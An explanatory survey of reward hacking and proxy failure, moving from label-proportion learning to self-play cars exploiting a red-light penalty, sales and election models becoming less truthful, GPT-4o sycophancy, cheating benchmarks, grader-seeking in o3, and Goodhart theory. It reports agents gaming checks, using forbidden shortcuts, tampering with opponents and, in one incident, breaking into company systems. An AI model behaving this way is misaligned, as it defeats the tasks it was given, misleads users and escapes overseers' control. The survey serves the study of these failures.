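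Comparisons between whole trajectories have a similar weakness. Ren and Xie show that when a learner is told only which of two trajectories is better, the number of comparisons it needs also grows as H⁴, but they treat the comparison model as fixed. The constants in their bound can grow exponentially with the range of possible totals, because when one drive is far better than another, the comparison nearly always comes out the same way.

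Splitting drives into segments is less useful for incident records. A clean drive split into ten segments just produces ten identical clean labels. Segments help only when a drive has an incident, by showing which segment it occurred in.

### One count for many drives

Sometimes the learner doesn't even have a total for each trajectory. A taxi company might have recordings of all its drives but know only that a depot had three incidents in a month. Researchers call this learning from label proportions, where the learner has every item in a group, or "bag", but knows only the share of items with a given label. The problem arises in online advertising, where Apple and Google protect privacy by reporting purchases by campaign rather than by user.

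The standard method is proportion matching. A model estimates the chance of an incident on each drive, and training adjusts the model until its average estimate for each month matches the recorded share of drives with incidents.

*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) proves how much data this kind of learning needs. Let k be the number of items in a bag and β the acceptable excess error. If one of the candidate models is exactly right, the number of items needed grows as k/β, compared with k³/β in an earlier guarantee. The number of bags needed therefore grows as 1/β, whatever their size. This makes one pooled count roughly as useful as one individual label, even if the bag contains a thousand drives.

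Suppose the recordings show tailgating on half of the drives, and the risk of an incident is 2 in 1,000 on those drives and 1 in 1,000 on the others. With a label for every drive, the engineer would need about 47,000 drives to detect the difference with the same power as before. If the engineer had only monthly incident counts for random groups of 1,000 drives, detecting it would take about 47,000 counts, covering 47 million drives. So many are needed because the number of drives with tailgating typically varies by only about 16 from month to month, which changes the expected count by 0.016 incidents.

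This calculation and the guarantee of Busa-Fekete and colleagues both assume that bags form at random. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* that real bags rarely do. Votes, for example, are grouped by region, and neighbours tend to vote alike. In their experiments, methods that rely on random bags performed suboptimally on non-random ones.

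One alternative also matches how often pairs or larger sets of items in a bag share a label. If a bag of two drives had one incident, estimates of 50% for each drive match the average, and so do estimates of 100% for one and 0% for the other. But the 50% estimates imply a 25% chance that both drives had an incident, and only one did, so comparing pairs favours the 100% and 0% estimates. With more such comparisons, fewer models fit the data.

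Non-random bags can also be more informative. If tailgating occurs on 90% of drives at one depot and 10% at another, the expected monthly counts are 1.9 and 1.1, and about 74 counts in total would be enough to detect the difference. However, Ma and colleagues assume that each label's probability depends only on what the learner can see of that item, so a confounder missing from the recordings, such as road type, would still bias the model.

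## What do agents do when the scored outcome is narrow or gameable?

More labels help a learner find out what raises the score, but they don't correct a faulty score. A score can be faulty because it is narrow, meaning it omits something that matters, or because it is gameable, meaning it can rise without the outcome it is supposed to record.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cupboards. This score is gameable because it improves while the home stays untidy. A score would be narrow if it ignored breakages, because the robot could then break plates while putting everything in its proper place and lose no reward.

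Measuring the intended outcome perfectly would fix a gameable score but not a narrow one. If every cupboard had a camera, the robot would gain nothing by hiding things, but it would still break plates. Fixing a narrow score requires deciding what else to count.

Researchers often call the results of both faults reward hacking, or raising the score without serving the designer's aim. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term for everything from flattering the user to rewriting the tests that check an agent's work. They point out that any score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

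It also matters whether designers trained the agent on the faulty score or only told it about the score. Training changes the agent's policy. An agent that is only told about the score, for example through an instruction to get the highest mark it can, approaches the task with habits it learned elsewhere.

### Driving around a red light

Sisask and colleagues trained cars by self-play for the streets of Tartu, using a score that was both narrow and gameable. A car gained 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached and lost up to 1 point for crossing a stop line on red. The stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so a car could move into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and enter the junction on red without that penalty.

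Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations that one of their two policies committed in the CARLA simulator. In roughly 18 of them (about 16%), the car used the oncoming lane to run the light. The researchers had trained the policy on a gameable score. A perfect record of which cars entered the junction on red would have included every case.

The reward terms suggest why the detour was worthwhile. In the tests, the researchers set every penalty to its maximum, so the penalty for crossing the line equalled the reward for four waypoints. Red lights in training lasted at most ten seconds, and a wait that long delayed about two waypoints, worth 0.5 points. Driving against the direction of a lane lost the agent about 0.025 points per tenth of a second, or 0.25 for a one-second detour. On these rough figures, a quick detour was the best option, followed by waiting and then crossing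 the line. A heavier penalty for crossing the line would not have helped, because the detour avoids the line.

The other 84% of the violations occurred because training and testing used different rules. In training, a car lost points only if it touched the line while the light was red. In testing, CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. Counting all 110 violations as reward hacking would overstate its frequency about sixfold.

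### Rules that the score left out

The same cars also regularly drove past stop signs at empty junctions, which shows the other fault, a narrow score. The policy had again trained on the score, and the reward had no term for stopping, so better measurement of collisions and red lights would not have changed this behaviour.

Sisask and colleagues looked for other missing rules by placing the policy in scenes on the Tartu map. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car went first in only one scene.

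This works among copies of one policy because they share the same habits, but it is less safe among people, who expect a car on a side road to wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as "effective but alien driving conventions" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. An incident count cannot rule out these conventions if every driver in the simulation shares them.

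The results at pedestrian crossings were similar. When a pedestrian was waiting, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward had no term for how a car should treat a pedestrian, so a near pass did not reduce it.

However, the cars also learned some rules that the reward omitted. In 127 of the 128 scenes where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed to the correct lane before turning. Turning across another lane probably risks a collision, so the collision penalty would have taught the rule indirectly. Training on a narrow score can still produce good behaviour that isn't scored directly, provided that the behaviour helps raise the score.

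Some missing rules are easy to add, but some scores stay narrow because nobody knows how to write the rule they lack. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising a car for passing a waiting pedestrian or for driving through a junction on red by any route. But they have not found a general way to determine whether a car gave way at a stop line.

### Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres

A similar reward produced far better results in an earlier project. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion km in Gigaflow, a simulator the team built at Apple. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, more than three times as far as American drivers travel per police-reported crash.

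The policy achieved this in favourable conditions. The researchers reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, let the policy act more often than in training and set every driver in the simulation to prioritise safety. The last change probably mattered a lot. In the Tartu training runs, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it didn't need to recognise them from camera images. The figure therefore shows that self-play can produce very reliable driving among careful copies of the policy, but it is little evidence of how safely the policy would drive on a city street.

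Gigaflow's policy also rarely ran red lights. On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, its violation rate was 0.04, compared with 2.82 for the Tartu policy that the researchers inspected. The different definitions of a violation explain most of this gap, but probably not all. If 16% of the Tartu policy's violations on these routes were detours, those detours alone would give a rate of about 0.45, 11 times Gigaflow's total.

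Sisask and colleagues find this puzzling because, as far as they know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalties in much the same way. The length of the red lights cannot explain the difference, since both Gigaflow and the Tartu training kept them to ten seconds or less. Gigaflow's designers took this precaution because an agent that values early rewards more than late ones becomes impatient, and they explain that with short waits it never gains by running the light.

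Extra practice is another possible explanation. Gigaflow's policy trained on 9,500 years of driving and the Tartu policy on 57. However, more practice also makes an agent more likely to find a loophole that increases its reward, so Gigaflow's low rate suggests that the detour was impossible there or didn't increase the reward. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's maps, where the lines and lanes may have made the detour harder, and its reward terms had different weights. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

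Its developers also spent a lot of time looking for errors in the record. They trained many policies, watched videos of collisions and of cars leaving the road, and separated bad driving from bugs. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because they had crossed a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that such bugs account for most of the recorded incidents once real ones become very rare.

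In outside tests on 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions. The researchers classified only five as both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's vehicle or because the scene began with two road users already overlapping. Further training to reduce that collision count would mostly teach the policy about the simulator's defects.

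The benchmarks also treat red lights differently. Running one lowers a car's score in CARLA but not in nuPlan. Because nuPlan's narrow score penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, a car can gain by driving through. Gigaflow's policy did not train on this score, but a policy that did would have a direct incentive to run red lights.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

Language models can also be trained on group outcomes, such as how many customers choose a product after reading about it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

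For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the first model to produce messages like the majority's choice. In a second version of the method, called text feedback, the first model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the product description, biography or article.

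The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
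|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

All six models won more contests after training, but five also made more false claims, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78.

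This score is narrow. It correctly recorded that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch, but it did not measure truthfulness. The models were trained on this score, so they picked up their new habits along with the gain in sales or votes.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training without text feedback and the deception figure from training with it. Its election figures come from two different models. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance.

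By the same calculation, only Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49, is clearly too large to be chance in this table. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. With these included, harm increased on nine of ten measures across the two models. If each measure were equally likely to go up or down, nine or more increases would happen about 1% of the time. The measures overlap, so the true probability is higher, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance.

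Llama's social media posts were an exception, containing less disinformation as they became more engaging. Llama had started with far more disinformation than Qwen, so it may have gained engagement by other means, such as a livelier style. When a score omits truthfulness, training can make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether falsehoods help win the audience.

Adding text feedback to the votes did not solve the problem. Such feedback can identify which parts of a pitch worked, but it still only concerns how to win the audience. It generally produced larger gains than training on the votes alone, while its effect on the harms was about the same on average.

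The models could also have gamed the score by learning to write text that appealed to the simulated audience, GPT-4o mini, but not to people. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% from the simulated audience. However, participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy and did not buy anything. El and Zou did not run this check for the election and social media tasks.

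### Training on user ratings

OpenAI trained on the reactions of real users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as sycophantic to the point of endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and, in its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable".

The training signal for a GPT-4o update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

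This case shows both faults. If a thumbs up is supposed to record that a reply helped, the score is gameable, because users may also give one for flattery that doesn't help them. If it is supposed to record only that the user was pleased, the score is accurate but narrow, because it leaves out what happens later. Someone who gets enthusiastic praise for a bad business plan may give a thumbs up today and lose their savings next year. OpenAI's account better fits the case of a narrow score, and the company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

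We can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because they were one signal among several and the announcement does not describe an experiment that removed them. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2023 and 2024 that had already found that language models favour agreement over truth and that training on human preferences can encourage this. OpenAI later concluded in its post-mortem that it should test for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

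Current models are still somewhat sycophantic. Phan and colleagues asked nine of them to estimate the probability of uncertain events, with and without a hint about what the user believed or had invested in. They measured how far the hint moved the estimate towards the user's side, as a share of the furthest it could have moved. For example, if a model estimates 40% without the hint and 46% when the user expects the event, it has moved 6 of a possible 60 points, or 10%. The nine models scored between 9% and 35%.

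Rewarding honesty directly can also go wrong. Phan and colleagues describe a training run that Anthropic reversed in 2026, partly because the agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The reward was gameable because disclaimers are a sign of honesty but take almost no effort to produce.

### Agents that are only told the score

Phan and colleagues' CheatBench benchmark tests agents that have not trained on the score in question. Each task gives the agent a goal, makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, and leaves a clue to a forbidden shortcut, such as another candidate's answer. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to use it does. The tasks range from mathematical research to board games.

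The table shows how often nine agents cheated. The overall figure averages ten categories, including the sycophancy measure, and the other columns show three of those categories.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Drawing competition | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 90% | 10% |
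| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

These scores are gameable by design, since an agent can pass without showing the skill the task is meant to test. The overall figure is itself an aggregate that hides differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average, but in the drawing competition one cheated in 90% of attempts and the other never did. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score comes from mathematics.

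The rates are high partly because honest work could not succeed in several tasks. In one, the agent had to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker rejected the true count and accepted only a planted number unrelated to the picture. CheatBench therefore measures what agents do when honest effort keeps failing, and agents would probably cheat less often on tasks they can complete honestly.

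An agent's cheating rate depends on both the model and its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to the computer. Most of the agents ran in harnesses made by their own developers. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 to a general-purpose harness, its average cheating rate outside the sycophancy category rose from 42% to 97%.

A low rate is no guarantee either. Phan and colleagues point out that it shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

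### Does it help to forbid cheating?

If agents cheat because they misunderstand what the user wants, a clear instruction should stop them. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. Part of the problem for these agents was that the original goal was stated too narrowly. It left the rule against cheating to common sense, and the agents mostly followed the rule once it was in the prompt.

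The same words reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate only from 75% to 59%. With a milder reminder to do its own work, the rate was 80%, slightly above the original 75%. Misunderstanding cannot explain most of this agent's cheating, or a case in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file with its next command.

Small changes to the goal can matter as much as a prohibition. Agents in an earlier chess test were told that it would measure their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do unaided. With that wording, GPT-6 Astra consulted a forbidden chess engine in 90% of games. When Phan and colleagues changed the wording to refer to "other players", its rate fell to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but GPT-6 Astra's drop from 18 games to 3 is too large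 to be luck. An impossible target seems to encourage cheating, perhaps because the agent concludes that outside help must be part of the task.

Agents also cheated when they suspected a test of their honesty. They cheated in 75% of the attempts where they voiced this suspicion and in 62% of the others. This difference does not establish that suspicion causes cheating, because an agent that finds the planted clue has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

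### Harder tasks and repeated games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured similar behaviour in text-based games such as Wordle. The researchers gave agents access to a simulated file system that contained, depending on the game, a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's instructions. The software automatically recorded whether the agent used any of these. The resulting figures are less open to dispute than CheatBench's, which often depend on a language model's judgement.

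One study tested 12 models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, in sequences of three games. On average, a model used a forbidden shortcut in 17% of sequences, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs, which some people would call clever play, in 35% of sequences, but they tampered with an opponent's instructions, which is clearly sabotage, in only 4%.

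Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models:

- **Difficulty:** Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle.
- **Pressure:** Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of the models cheated less under pressure.
- **Rules:** Forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it.

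In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A test with a single short game would miss much of this behaviour.

The average cheating rate in CheatBench is 57%, more than three times the rate Roth and colleagues found. The tasks and definitions differ, and many of CheatBench's tasks are harder or impossible, so the gap does not show that agents became three times as dishonest within a few months. Phan and colleagues provide better evidence of change over time because they gave the same tasks to old and new models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than their successors. The older models found fewer of the clues, which suggests less ability, but they were also less likely to use the clues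 they did find.

### From training to new tasks

Training on one gameable score can affect how an agent treats another, so the difference between trained and told agents is not absolute. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models that were rewarded for simple kinds of gaming went on to tamper with their own reward. In a 2026 experiment, agents trained on deliberately vulnerable tasks then attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards.

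Training may explain some of the cheating in both benchmarks. Developers now train agents heavily on tasks with automatic checks, such as passing a set of software tests. If some of those checks are gameable, an agent can learn to look for weaknesses in whatever measures it, even in a new task that merely mentions a score. Neither benchmark can confirm this, because neither compares models that differ only in their training.

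Phan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised the company's research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigation identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

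## Why does optimising the score break the proxy, and what limits the damage?

Suppose a driver has 10 units of care to divide between two kinds of harm. The incident count includes collisions, but it leaves out the harm to cyclists whom the driver passes too closely. If x units go towards preventing collisions and y = 10 − x towards giving cyclists room, the harms are:

counted harm = 10/(1 + x)

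uncounted harm = 10/(1 + y)

| Care for counted harm (x) | Counted harm | Uncounted harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 10.91 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 4.44 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10.00 | 10.91 |

Up to an even split, total harm falls along with counted harm, so the count is a good guide. Beyond that point, total harm rises while counted harm keeps falling. A driver who minimises the count will choose x = 10. Compared with an even split, this cuts counted harm from 1.67 to 0.91 but raises total harm from 3.33 to 10.91. Most of that increase comes from the last unit of care, which prevents 0.09 of counted harm and adds 5 of uncounted harm.

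The count is accurate, and the driver hasn't exploited a loophole. The damage occurs because a driver can only take so much care, and the score gives no credit for taking care around cyclists. A driving policy doesn't get tired, but it faces similar trade-offs. For example, waiting behind a cyclist takes time, which lowers a score that rewards progress.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The harder a task is to measure,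 the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

In the example, a driver on a fixed wage who splits care evenly out of habit causes 3.33 units of harm. A bonus for low incident counts would raise that to 10.91. But the case for a fixed wage depends on the driver taking care without being paid for it. A driver who took no care on a fixed wage would cause 20 units of harm, and the bonus would nearly halve that. A policy that starts from random behaviour is like this second driver, so weakening its incentives does not by itself make it behave carefully.

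Tasks also don't always compete. A driver who slows down on a narrow street only to lower the collision count still protects cyclists.

### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a more general result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another. A system that keeps optimising the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, just as the driver reduces y to zero.

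How much this matters depends on how bad the lowest value is. Uncounted harm in the example can't exceed 10, but if the formula were 10/y, the harm would grow without limit as y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which people's overall utility becomes arbitrarily low. They also find that people can do better if the objective takes the whole state of the world into account, for example by discouraging changes to the omitted attributes, or if people can revise the proxy during optimisation.

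Judging the damage also requires asking what the optimised policy replaces. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible agent, and that this comparison can't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. They suggest two other reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the other is the usually much lower value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

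As a loose application, suppose the policy replaces human drivers who split their care evenly between the two harms. Total harm rises from 3.33 to 10.91. Complete neglect of both harms would bring it to 20, so the policy undoes 45% of the benefit of careful driving. The same policy would be an improvement if it replaced drivers who took no care.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Carelessness is only one reason a measure can fail once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

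Regressional effects come from noise. If a driver's score is the sum of caution and luck, picking the highest scorers also favours lucky drivers. When caution and luck are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, a driver who scores 4 points above average will typically be 2 points above average in caution. The selected drivers are still more cautious than average, and more data on each driver reduces the error.

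Extremal effects occur when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. Few people devote all their care to avoiding collisions, so we would learn little about what happens at x = 10 from records of ordinary drivers, even if we collected more data from them.

Causal effects occur when the proxy correlates with the aim but does not cause it, as with several of the failed surrogate endpoints in medicine. Adversarial effects require another agent with its own goals, such as a company that lowers its disengagement rate by making its safety drivers wait before taking over.

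These effects can occur together. An engineer who picks the policy with the lowest incident count out of thousands will probably get one that is both lucky and unusual.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective:

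J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The incident count is hackable because moving from x = 5 to x = 8 lowers counted harm and raises the total.

Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the weights determine the direction in which reward increases. Unless this direction is the same for the proxy and the true objective, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy and lower the true objective. A score that gave harm to cyclists 99% of its proper weight would therefore still be hackable.

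The definition does not measure how much harm hacking would do or how likely training is to produce it. If the score gave cyclists 99% of their proper weight, the policy that maximises it would be almost the best policy overall.

Proxies are easier to trust when the agent has fewer policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable pairs of reward functions exist for any finite set of policies. If the driver could choose only whole values of x from 0 to 5, lower counted harm would always mean lower total harm. Adding 6 to the choices would make the count hackable.

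### What does a correlation guarantee?

An engineer might check a proxy by measuring its correlation with the true objective. Suppose five recorded drivers spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of care on preventing collisions, and the rest on cyclists. Across these drivers, the correlation between counted and total harm is 0.99. But a driver who minimises counted harm causes 10.91 units of total harm, compared with 6 for the worst of the five.

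Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate what a correlation between the proxy and the true reward can guarantee. They build on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure the correlation r over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces, such as a policy that copies the recorded drivers. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

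Let g be the new policy's improvement on the proxy, in standard deviations. Its improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two behave identically. If there were only one situation and the new policy always braked in it, χ² would be 1 if the reference drivers braked half the time, 9 if they braked one time in ten, and infinite if they never braked.

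The table gives the guaranteed improvement when the proxy improves by one standard deviation.

| Correlation | χ² = 1 | χ² = 2 | χ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.52 | −2.19 |

If the number is negative, the policy could be worse than the reference, but it isn't necessarily. With a correlation of 0.9, a given improvement in the proxy is reassuring only if it takes a small change in behaviour.

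The guarantee no longer holds if the new policy does things the reference policy never does, because the recordings contain no evidence about those actions. This is why a correlation of 0.99 among the five drivers does not guarantee that a driver at x = 10 is safe for cyclists.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A small driving policy that receives only the positions of roads and nearby vehicles has no information about how it is scored, but a large language model may have a lot. The language model can learn to predict what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, and then produce that even if its developers want something else.

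Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

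They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

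| Version | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wanted could have spoiled the test, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a trap. In one transcript the researchers reproduce, a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that.

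Reinforcement learning seems to have specifically increased the grader's influence on the model, rather than making the model more responsive to any belief about what people want. Fourteen coding evaluations tested this with harmless preferences, such as a preference for double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other.

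The honesty result is more limited because it compares only two versions from a single run. The strength of the trend also varied between the coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found further evidence in another model, gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

Reward-seeking makes a flawed proxy harder to repair. Developers usually try to fix the proxy by adding training cases where it conflicts with the true objective. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in those cases will score highly on them too, so they don't train it out of reward-seeking.

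More diverse training may even make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, where this happens even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any habit that scores well in that round, and a habit suited to one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. After 20 rounds on that one task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are instead split equally among four tasks, each task's own habit doubles only 5 times, while reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times and ends up about 33 times as common as any of the task-specific habits.

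Real training is much less tidy, and researchers have mostly debated these pressures qualitatively. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They have tested it on several models and training pipelines. They want to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

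### Research agents that hacked less

Selecting agents by a score does not always make them hack more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The rewrites change how the agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and what instructions it gives its language model, but the model itself stays the same.

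Each version of the agent worked on a set of research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. While working, it could see a public score for each solution. The system then graded the agent's final solutions on private data and kept that version only if its grade beat the previous best. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

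The researchers tested for reward hacking on a different kind of task, writing faster code for graphics processors. The agents could see how much faster their code ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 test cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%.

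The fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. The researchers measured the fall along only one line of successive agents, and they don't know which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an instruction the system added to the agent's prompts, reminding the model that its score would depend on private data and that it should prefer robust solutions. Instructions also affected some agents in CheatBench.

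The result is consistent with the o3 findings. Reinforcement learning changed o3's parameters to earn more reward, whereas AIDE² changed only the code around a fixed model. AIDE² also selected agents by a grade they could not see, so an agent that exploited flaws in the public score gained nothing unless the trick also worked on the private data. Selecting agents by a grade seems much less dangerous when they can't directly optimise it.

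### Held-out outcomes as a check

The private grade is a held-out outcome, which developers measure but do not use as the training signal. For the driver with 10 units of care, an engineer could train on collisions and separately measure how much room cyclists get. As x rises from 5 to 6, counted harm falls from 1.67 to 1.43, but the held-out harm to cyclists rises from 1.67 to 2. The engineer could then stop training or change the score.

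An engineer might leave a measurable outcome out of the score because measuring it at scale is impractical. For example, they might be able to measure passing distances on a few hundred test drives but not on millions of training drives. Another reason is that including an outcome makes it a target, so it no longer provides independent evidence.

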